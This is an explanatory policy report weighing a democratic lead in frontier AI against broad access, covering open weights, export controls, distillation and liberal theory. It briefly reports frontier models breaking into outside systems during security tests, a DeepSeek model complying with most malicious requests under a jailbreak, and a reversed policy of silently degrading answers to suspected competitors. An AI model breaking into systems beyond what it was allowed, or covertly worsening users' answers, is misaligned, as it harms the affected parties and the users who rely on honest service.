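# Western Lead or Broad Access: Which Serves Liberal Values Better in Frontier AI

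## What the question is and the terms it needs

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about who should hold the most capable AI systems if liberal societies are to stay liberal. One camp wants the democracies, led by the United States, to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals and restrict what those rivals can obtain. The other wants the technology in many hands, so that no government or company has unaccountable control of it. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) describes the dispute as a choice between spreading powerful AI and containing it.

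Both camps take seriously the possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. If AI remained an ordinary office tool, its ownership would be a question of competition law. Both sides fear that controlling transformative AI would be more like controlling an army. In this debate, "power concentration" means a state in which so few people control advanced AI that others can no longer check them.

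### Liberal values, and whose they are

"Liberal values" is a vague phrase, so this report uses it to mean five things that an observer can check. Individual rights means that people can speak, worship, organise and keep a private life without an official's permission, and can win in court when an official interferes. Limited and removable power means that there are things the people in charge may not do, and that others can dismiss them peacefully. Rule of law means that the same public rules bind officials and citizens. Pluralism means that there are rival parties, newspapers, churches and firms that do not all depend on one patron. Government by consent means that the people who live under the rules choose who makes them, from real alternatives.

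These do not always occur together. A country can hold elections and still jail journalists. A benevolent monopolist could respect everyone's rights for years while nobody had any means of removing him. Much of the argument about AI concerns unchecked power that its holder has not yet misused.

Calling these values Western is contentious. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argued that a value is universal if people anywhere may have reason to hold it, and that the West's own commitment to democracy is mostly a product of the last few centuries. He found one of the earliest calls for tolerance and the protection of minorities in the inscriptions of the Indian emperor Ashoka, from the third century BC. A "Western lead" is therefore best defined as the time by which the best models from the United States and its allies are ahead of the best Chinese ones, without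 implying that liberal values belong to those countries. If Sen is right, people in Lagos or Chengdu count as much as people in Ohio in judging whether such a lead serves those values.

### The technical vocabulary

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer adjusts during training until the outputs become useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Which models count as frontier therefore changes, and a person can favour publishing last year's frontier model while wanting this year's kept secure.

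Compute means the chips and data centres that a developer needs to train a model and that anyone needs to run one. Compute for running models matters more than it once did. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers now get better answers to hard problems by letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it replies. Two owners of identical weights can therefore get quite different performance if one can afford more chips.

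Open weights are trained parameters that a developer has published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and source code, from downloadable ones, whose developers usually publish only the weights and architecture. Publication is also permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies in favour of the practice, concedes that the original developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

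Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send a technology abroad or to give it to foreign nationals. In AI, the best-known ones concern chips. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, the United States has tightened its controls repeatedly, and officials have been closing the loopholes that let Chinese firms get advanced processors through overseas subsidiaries. Export controls can stop a shipment of chips at customs, but not the spread of a file that is already on public servers.

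Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make a small, cheap version of a large, expensive one. It becomes contentious when a competitor buys ordinary access to a model and trains its own model on the answers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts one such dispute, in which the letter's signatories defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations. Distillation complicates any plan to restrict abilities to a few developers, because rivals can learn from a model's answers even if the company that built it publishes nothing and only sells a service.

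### Six rungs of access

This dispute needs finer distinctions than "open" and "closed." Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six levels of release by what the developer hands out, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud access to downloadable and fully open. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argued that release differs from access, because a model can be free to download yet unusable for people who lack the hardware, skill or documentation. Distributed access is easier to discuss in levels defined by what the recipient can do with a model.

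1. Using a service. The model runs on machines that the developer controls, and the developer can watch, refuse and cut people off. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI; across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth.
2. Adapting a model. The user trains an existing model further on data of their own, which engineers call fine-tuning. It takes little data and compute compared with the original training. A developer can offer this as a service without giving up the weights, and can then withdraw it.
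3. Holding the weights. The user has a private copy that the developer cannot monitor or recall. Large models still need serious equipment: Solaiman and colleagues reckoned in early 2025 that the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small distilled versions of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek could run on a personal computer.
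4. Having the compute to run it at scale. One copy may serve a laboratory, but a national health service needs a great many running at once. An institution without data centres has to rent them, and the landlord can refuse. Customers of AI services already depend indirectly on an even smaller set of cloud companies, as the British policy institute Chatham House pointed out in 2024.
5. Being able to train one. Whoever relies on published weights relies on somebody choosing to publish the next set. Training at the frontier is beyond nearly everyone, including the so-called middle powers, countries with real resources but no developer to match the American or Chinese ones. Chatham House offers BLOOM as a hopeful case, an open model that a consortium of over 1,000 researchers released in 2022. It was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was by then two years old.
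6. Having a say in the rules. These settle who may use a model, what it must refuse and when a developer has to stop. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate the democratisation of governance from that of use, development and profits, and warn that these goals sometimes conflict. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contains an example of such a conflict: regulators instead of developers would run the tiers of access, which gives public bodies more say, and a ceiling on capability would limit what any individual could get.

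People who only use an AI service get its benefits but no power over the supplier. Having model weights, compute or the ability to train models gives them varying degrees of independence from the supplier, which matters for pluralism. Consent depends on having a say in the rules, which voters can have without ever using AI. A claim that AI "is spreading" is therefore of little use unless it specifies what kind of access has spread.

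### Two dimensions in one question

The phrase "a narrow Western lead" has two meanings, and people switch between them. It can mean a short lead, with the best American model a few months ahead of the best Chinese one. It can also mean a lead of any length held by only a few organizations, such as three companies and a government department. The length of the lead and the number of holders are separate quantities, and there are examples of every combination.

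| | Few holders in the leading bloc | Many holders in the leading bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | Proposed: scarce chips for rivals and a frontier confined to a handful of accountable labs, as The Next Web describes Anthropic's position | Proposed: American leadership with a "plural" frontier and open weights, as in the letter that Microsoft published |
| Short lead | Feared: a "bipolar world" of American and Chinese frontier systems, if the developers on both sides keep their weights private | Real: the situation since July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the frontier with weights that anyone can download, as Axios reported |

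The term "bipolar world" comes from Amodei, who contrasted it with a unipolar one to argue for strict chip controls. The condition about private weights is an addition to his term, since two rival blocs could also publish everything. The word "accountable", in the cell for a long lead with few holders, is a claim that needs evidence.

Many bad arguments in this field establish something about how long the West's lead should be and then draw a conclusion about how widely that lead should be shared, or the reverse. Showing that China's government would use a lead in AI to entrench itself and coerce its neighbours would support a long Western lead, but it wouldn't settle whether two American firms or two hundred should share it. Nor would China catching up be justified just because a lead held by two firms would threaten self-government.

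The length of the lead and the number of holders are not fully independent. If an American developer publishes weights for American start-ups, companies in Shenzhen can download them too. Anyone who wants both a long lead and many holders must either spread access without publishing the weights, or accept that rivals will get the models and rely on an advantage in something else, most obviously compute.

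### How the dispute took shape

The academic version of the argument is older than the commercial one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, when the leading developers still published most of their research. He judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good. For the long term, he distinguished a control problem (how to design very advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend) from a political problem (how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good), and he found that openness has opposing effects on the two.

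On the control problem, Bostrom reasons that if everybody has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose making a finished system safe takes six more months of work. A developer with a long lead can do that work and still finish first, but in a close race, a developer who stops to do it loses first place to someone less careful. A close race helps with the political problem, though, because it makes it less likely that one developer can monopolise the benefits. Bostrom quoted Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

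Bostrom argued that how openness affects the distribution of power depends on what limits AI progress, a point later advocates of openness seldom mention. If compute is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms leaves influence roughly with those who already have wealth or state power. If the bottleneck is one last clever idea, openness lets a small team combine that idea with the shared research and win, which raises the chance that a small group gains control of the future. He did not know which bottleneck would matter more. Developers have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, which suggests that compute has been the tighter constraint so far, though a training method that needs less compute could change that.

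Practice moved away from openness soon after he wrote. Chatham House traces the change through OpenAI, which at first held back its GPT-2 language model for fear of abuse and by February 2023 said its original thinking about openness was wrong. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI published opposing arguments within days of each other. Zuckerberg, releasing Llama 3.1, defended open models as a guard against a few companies holding all the power. Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world must choose between a democratic AI under American leadership and an authoritarian one, with "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). Then in January 2025 a cheaply trained model from DeepSeek unsettled the markets. Some took it as proof that chip controls had failed, but Amodei read it as evidence that they were working and wanted them kept.

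The competing positions became public together in July 2026. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and Kimi K3 appeared. On 24 July, a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the open-weights letter, which eventually had more than 270 signatories by Microsoft's count. Anthropic declined to sign. Its response on 27 July stressed the dangers of misuse and of more powerful authoritarian models, but denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. A day later, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, by Willison's count, asked Washington to help develop international tools for deliberately pacing the technology, which doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

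Financial interests partly explain the companies' positions. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they possess. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising and loses little when models become cheap. But OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, as did Google, which also sells mostly closed models.

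## The case for a Western lead

The argument for a Western lead starts from a fear of permanent dictatorship. Dario Amodei is its best-known advocate and developed it in four essays between October 2024 and June 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a starker version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In their own terms, the argument has five premises:

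1. Powerful AI would give whoever holds it autonomous weapons, total surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person, and superior strategy.
2. Every dictator so far has needed people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI removes that need, so an autocracy that has it could become permanent.
3. Only comparably powerful AI can defend against these tools. And because AI can help to build better AI, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead.
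4. The main bottleneck is advanced chips, which democracies control.
5. Democracies can correct their own abuses of power.

They conclude that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead and deny authoritarian rivals, China above all, the means to catch up.

### Weapons, surveillance and the end of disobedience

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

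A government with such a system could command millions of armed drones, enough to beat a foreign army or follow every citizen. It could read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. It could give each citizen an AI companion that spent years shaping their opinions. It could also ask what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" for advice. He grants that some of these tools have legitimate uses, and that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence.

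How much a lead would matter in war depends on how much AI speeds up weapons development. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which, by his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of normal progress. But if factories and test ranges limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the same lead would equal only four to six years, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq.

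Aschenbrenner also thinks the leader could disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones. Amodei says only that he isn't confident deterrence would hold. He adds that a conquest by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where nuclear retaliation made sense. Amodei's claim is easier to defend because it requires only a serious chance of disaster.

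The claim about repression matters more for liberal values because it concerns whether people can ever remove their rulers. Amodei argues that human enforcers often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Aschenbrenner argues that replacing them with a robotic army and police force that obeyed one leader would end coups and popular uprisings. Amodei sees a similar economic danger. Rulers have to take some account of the population because the economy needs its work, and ordinary people could lose that leverage if AI did the work instead.

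Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites the present-day case of Xinjiang, where security agencies used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed. This is good evidence that AI multiplies what a police force can do, but weaker evidence that AI can replace one, since officers still make the arrests. A regime may not need to replace its whole force, though, because if it needs only a tenth as many enforcers, it can choose the most loyal ones.

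### Why being ahead matters, and why chips do

Amodei argues that defences could keep up with a rival's drones or hackers only with a comparable "country of geniuses" behind them, so the outcome depends on how much powerful AI each side has. He also worries that each generation of AI can help design the next, which could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close.

In February 2025, however, Amodei told Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, that a gap of more than two years between the United States and China wasn't feasible. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader could gain permanent supremacy through AI that builds AI. Amodei treats that outcome as a possibility to insure against, which softens the conflict, but keeping an autocracy from gaining permanent supremacy and buying time are still different reasons for wanting a lead.

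The argument that a lead would give developers time for safety work applies Bostrom's point about close races to states. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American developers might spend six months of a two-year lead on making their systems safe. Anthropic's paper estimates that a lead of 12 to 24 months is achievable if Washington acts. It also gives reasons to distrust Chinese developers' current safety work. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests using a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

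A lead over China does not by itself slow the race between American companies. Amodei responds that a single law can bind all of these companies, whereas no authority stands above the American and Chinese governments. In June 2026 he proposed such a law, which would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. Until a similar law is in force, competition between American companies can use up the time that a lead over China provides.

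Chips matter to the case for a Western lead because developers put efficiency gains into better models. Amodei gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%, an invention that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Developers still spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model. So cheap Chinese models don't show that chips have stopped mattering, and Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of them. He argued that a $1 billion smuggling trade can stay hidden but a $100 billion one can't.

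Anthropic adds that better algorithms are no substitute for compute, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to them. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

Aschenbrenner disagreed that chips were the bottleneck. In 2024 he thought that the chips China could already make were good enough, and that the largest training runs would be short of electricity instead. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also expected Chinese spies to steal the key algorithms, or the weights themselves, unless American labs greatly improved their security. On his account, that security matters more than export controls. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting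 banned ones in foreign data centres and distilling American models. How well export controls work in practice, and whether they provoke the rivalry they are meant to help win, are separate and heavily contested questions.

### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei turned the argument into a plan, which he called an "entente strategy" after the title of a forthcoming paper from the RAND research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting AI for military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) to any country that supported its effort to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.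 As more countries accepted, the remaining autocracies would be isolated and would eventually do better to take the same offer. The optimistic result is an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition on different terms. Members would share chips freely, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. This is easier to defend on liberal grounds than the 2024 bargain, because a country has to give up certain uses of AI but doesn't have to join a campaign to spread democracy. Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a member, including the United States, had broken the rules.

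Anthropic's paper sketches what success and failure might look like in 2028. In the good scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and deterred distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Beijing puts them to use faster than its rivals, its hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer markets. The scenarios show what Anthropic hopes for and fears, but they are not evidence that the policies would lead to these outcomes. In the good scenario, the few labs at the frontier are all in the United States, so what the paper calls democratic leadership would mean that a few American companies hold the leading models.

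The plan depends on politics as much as on engineering because its central instrument is a coalition. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them less convincing on political coalitions than on computing and energy, which is a problem for the plan.

Amodei does not assume that democracies are safe hands. In January 2026 he ranked the actors he feared, in this order:

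- the Chinese Communist Party, which combines skill in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state;
- democracies with competitive AI, because tools that need few operators could get round the usual safeguards;
- undemocratic countries that host large data centres and could seize them;
- AI companies, which lack a state's legitimacy but reach tens or hundreds of millions of users.

He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can also turn on them. His five defences reflect that worry. First, he would refuse to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese state. Second, he would supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies. Third, he would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Fourth, he would build an international taboo against the worst abuses of AI, some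 of which he would class as crimes against humanity. Fifth, he would closely scrutinise AI companies and their ties to government. The June essay adds a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and a right for anyone facing official action to have AI advice as good as the government's.

These are proposals, and Amodei observes that existing safeguards are eroding in some democracies. The premise that democracies correct their abuses therefore depends partly on laws that legislators have yet to pass. Aschenbrenner has a better reason for preferring democracies. He says he believes in freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so trusts institutions that can find and fix mistakes. This is a strong argument against a permanent Chinese dictatorship, and it also counts against making any other power, including a coalition of democracies, impossible to correct.

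### Altman's version

Sam Altman shares the fear of authoritarian AI, but relies more on spreading American systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future and urges US* lists the four parts of his July 2024 plan: stronger security, more infrastructure, trade diplomacy for AI, and new models for global norms. Altman also wanted a lead, and Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* quotes his call for security measures so that "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models".

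On chips, Altman differs from Amodei mostly in emphasis. Altman's "commercial diplomacy", as The Next Web describes it, pairs export controls with the active export of American AI to friendly states, whereas Amodei treats the controls as nearly all that matters. Amodei scorns the idea that America wins by spreading its technology. He compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. That criticism is aimed at a third position, held by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China into making its own. Altman and Amodei disagree little about friendly countries, since Anthropic's paper also recommends that Washington promote exports of American AI.

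Altman and Amodei differ more on openness. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, which suits Altman's plan to equip allied governments and developers. Amodei told ChinaTalk that what matters is how powerful a model is, and that whether it is open is mostly a red herring. He doesn't want a very powerful model to reach China, whether by theft or by publication. The two have also differed on regulation. Altman told lawmakers that the state should fund safety testing rather than make developers wait for approval, while Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a release. Altman's plan gets useful systems to more people sooner, but it leaves their governments dependent on American suppliers wherever they get the service without the weights.

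### Does the argument require dominance?

Even if an autocracy with the best AI in the world would be a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that democracies should dominate. A rough balance of power would also keep any autocracy from leading, and it would leave each bloc with a rival strong enough to check it. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one aren't the only options, even if the American one might be preferable. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the entente strategy as contrary to America's own security interests.

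Amodei replies that parity might not last, because China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses and has a large industrial base to build on. AI that improves AI could widen any small lead. A close race would also push both sides to skip safety work. Finally, he argues that a balance of power between countries wouldn't necessarily prevent tyranny within them. Several blocs might each have powerful AI and, like the superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, be unable to defeat one another while repressing their own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves with.

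The replies about instability and racing are good reasons for a margin of safety, but not for supremacy. The feedback that might let Beijing pull far ahead could do the same for Washington, and then no outside power could restrain an American government that had gone wrong. The reply about tyranny applies equally to a balanced world and to one in which America leads, because people in China would have no powerful AI of their own in either.

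Amodei's statements of the goal also vary. In 2024 he wanted military superiority. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the plan "isn't just like, crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work, and that a lead should put America in a strong position to negotiate international rules. In January 2026 he wrote that a predominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their repression. Self-defence requires little more than parity, bargaining requires an advantage for as long as the talks last, and only containment requires lasting dominance. The five premises support self-defence well and bargaining fairly well. The case for containment also assumes that the dominant bloc would restrain itself. Current Affairs attacks Amodei on this point, accusing him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing the tools to the American military. The case also assumes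 that rivals would tolerate being contained, although they may see the bloc's precautions as preparation for attack.

### How a lead might help people inside an autocracy

A Western lead helps a dissident in Chengdu only if someone makes use of it. Automated repression requires a certain level of AI, and better American models don't raise that level. In Anthropic's good scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so the lead alone delays the danger by a year or two. A shortage of chips in China might help for longer, because monitoring a billion people takes a lot of compute even when the model is good enough.

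Amodei has two ideas for using the time a Western lead would provide. Corr (2025) puts them in sequence in a sympathetic account, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. First, democracies would offer China the civilian benefits of AI if it stops its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Then they would use AI to defeat censorship, and better-informed Chinese citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms themselves.

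Amodei's own account of trade with China raises a doubt about the bargain. He notes that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise the country, and that it "very much didn't happen". Attaching conditions might succeed where unconditional trade failed, but a ruler who no longer needs his people's cooperation has less reason to accept conditions in return for medicine that would keep them content. Amodei also wrote in 2025 that everyone should benefit from AI, including people in authoritarian countries, and told ChinaTalk that American companies should sell China the use of their models for drug development and energy while blocking military requests. This is humane and would spread benefits without spreading weights, but it weakens the threat to withhold those benefits, because China could buy them anyway. The plan works only if democracies hold back something valuable, and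 Amodei doesn't say which benefits those would be.

The information campaign is more promising in principle. Repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from discovering how many others share their discontent. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, on a channel that the authorities can't block or monitor. Yet in the ChinaTalk interview he doubted that a flash drive of model weights would help a citizen resist an autocracy with the biggest clusters. The two views are compatible if the dissident's AI runs on powerful machines abroad. But the dissident would then need a connection to use it, and a government can jam signals, confiscate phones and jail the people who carry them.

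Timing is the harder problem. Amodei expects free information to tilt countries towards democracy gradually, in what he calls "a long and protracted fight", though he says he is much less confident in these ideas than in his forecasts for medicine. Unless the coalition can extend its lead beyond 12 to 24 months, the autocracy will have automated police while reformers are still organising. A lead is therefore easier to justify as a way to protect people outside China from coercion, and to slow the export of surveillance tools to other autocrats, than as a way to free people inside China.

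### The charge of self-interest

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that the companies promoting the idea of an AI race have benefited from it. It reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) Scale AI and Palantir pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China while winning large defence contracts. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also backed RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

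The article's evidence about China matters more than its evidence about motives. Beijing's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on getting AI into industry. The government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

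An advocate of a lead can accept most of this. A sales pitch can be true, and Transformer grants that some of those who make it are sincere. The fear of AI-powered repression depends on whether the Party would use AGI that way once it had it, not on whether China is aiming for AGI today. The Party's record in Xinjiang makes such use easy to believe. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to join the race late, after it had seen what the technology could do. The evidence does weaken the case for urgency. If China isn't racing to build AGI, democracies have more time to write safeguards and less excuse for skipping them.

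Companies have used the race with China to argue against safety rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei accepted the general argument that China can jump ahead if America slows down alone. He saw chip controls as the solution because they would widen America's lead without requiring American developers to move faster. Nvidia also wants America to win, but concludes that it should sell its chips more widely.

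## The case for broadly distributed access

Advocates of broad access doubt that any government or company would restrain itself for long if nobody could force it to. They have five arguments for spreading AI more widely. Advocates often combine several in a single essay or open letter, but the arguments have different roots in liberal thought and call for different kinds of access. Some require published weights, while others require only a few more competing companies.

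### Rival powers and kind masters

In *Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed American constitution's division of power among offices. He expected officials to be ambitious and didn't trust written limits to restrain them, so he wanted each to have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. Karl Popper generalised the point in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted political philosophers to ask how institutions can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. Since Plato, they had asked who should rule, which invites the answer "the wisest". By Popper's standard, it wouldn't be enough for Anthropic to be more careful than its competitors, or for Washington to be more liberal than Beijing, because either could change.

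The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), used similar reasoning against a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can make one that is useful for everything except harm. He argues that a developer who must guarantee safety will therefore keep the full model and sell a restricted service. Employees of a few companies would then have the full model and could use it to stay ahead of outsiders in building the next one. Anyone who wants power would try to steal the weights, bribe an insider, or get onto the board that grants the licences. Howard expects a society of "haves", such as big companies, governments and organised criminals, and "have-nots", who are limited to narrow,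 restricted AI services. He adds that the companies with the full models would know far more than the governments trying to regulate them.

His most persuasive point is about regulation, and Asawa and Gonzalez made a similar one in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026). Most people who understand frontier models work for the labs, and the labs also decide which outside evaluators get access and how much they may publish. Under these conditions, a regulator has legal authority but must rely on the company's own account of the facts.

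Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of how developers train it. Users who caused harm would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in the riskiest cases, pass an audit first. He reasoned that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it. But a rule about customers' use would have missed the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because they happened during security tests. Howard also thought limits on training were unenforceable, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, now puts the cost of a frontier model in the billions, which makes it much less plausible that volunteers could train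 one.

Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, makes a different version of the argument. He wrote that large institutions running open models at scale could hold smaller bad actors in check, and that secrecy would fail anyway because a spy can carry a model out on a thumb drive. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 he was still warning against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies, institutions or governments. His 2024 argument doesn't address that danger, because it relies on large institutions to police small actors. That provides order, but Madison also wanted the large ones controlled, which takes rivals of roughly equal strength. That strength depends partly on compute, and Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are getting bigger and need ever larger data centres. It warns that concentrated power could be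 the "default path".

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for wanting checks on the powerful even when they behave well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices at will and without answering for it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even when the master doesn't interfere, because the slave still acts only with the master's permission and has reason to flatter him and guess his moods. By contrast, a tax interferes with people's choices but doesn't dominate them if they control the law that imposes it.

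Konwinski describes a case that fits Pettit's definition, though he doesn't mention Pettit. Under one policy, Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers protested, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. The reversal shows that customers have some influence, but a customer who gets a slightly worse answer can't easily tell whether the model has reached its limit or the company has worsened the answer.

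Pettit's theory supports more than one remedy for domination. People can gain enough power of their own to resist, which he calls reciprocal power, or a legal authority can stop the strong from interfering at will, which he calls constitutional provision. He relies mostly on the law. Giving everyone model weights is a form of reciprocal power. A law requiring AI companies to announce changes, give reasons and hear appeals would be constitutional provision, and it could reduce domination even if nobody published a model. Pettit also distinguishes domination by the state from domination by private people. Wide access might protect citizens from their government while giving employers, landlords and abusive spouses new ways to watch people who depend on them.

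### Many experiments instead of one plan

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* explains why central planners fail even when they are clever and mean well. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle this week, and no office can collect it all in time. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users cut back without knowing what caused the shortage.

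John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people discover good ways to live by trying them. He would have tolerated state-run schools only as one among many competing experiments, because he feared that a single system would mould everyone alike. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that good things such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no formula ranks them correctly for everyone. If he is right, even a planner with perfect information couldn't choose on everyone's behalf.

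Mill's worry about schools applies to an AI assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health, religion and politics. If one company sets the assistant's default answers, a mistake in them reaches all of its users at once. The software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske, in *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, wants "billions of experiments in human flourishing" instead.

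In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and colleagues object to most leading developers' goal of building large autonomous systems that outperform people. They argue that this goal treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when much of it comes from people working together, and that it concentrates decisions in an engineering elite. They would redirect research money towards tools that help people cooperate, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as models. They want to change what developers build as well as who holds it, so publishing the weights of a system designed to replace workers wouldn't satisfy them.

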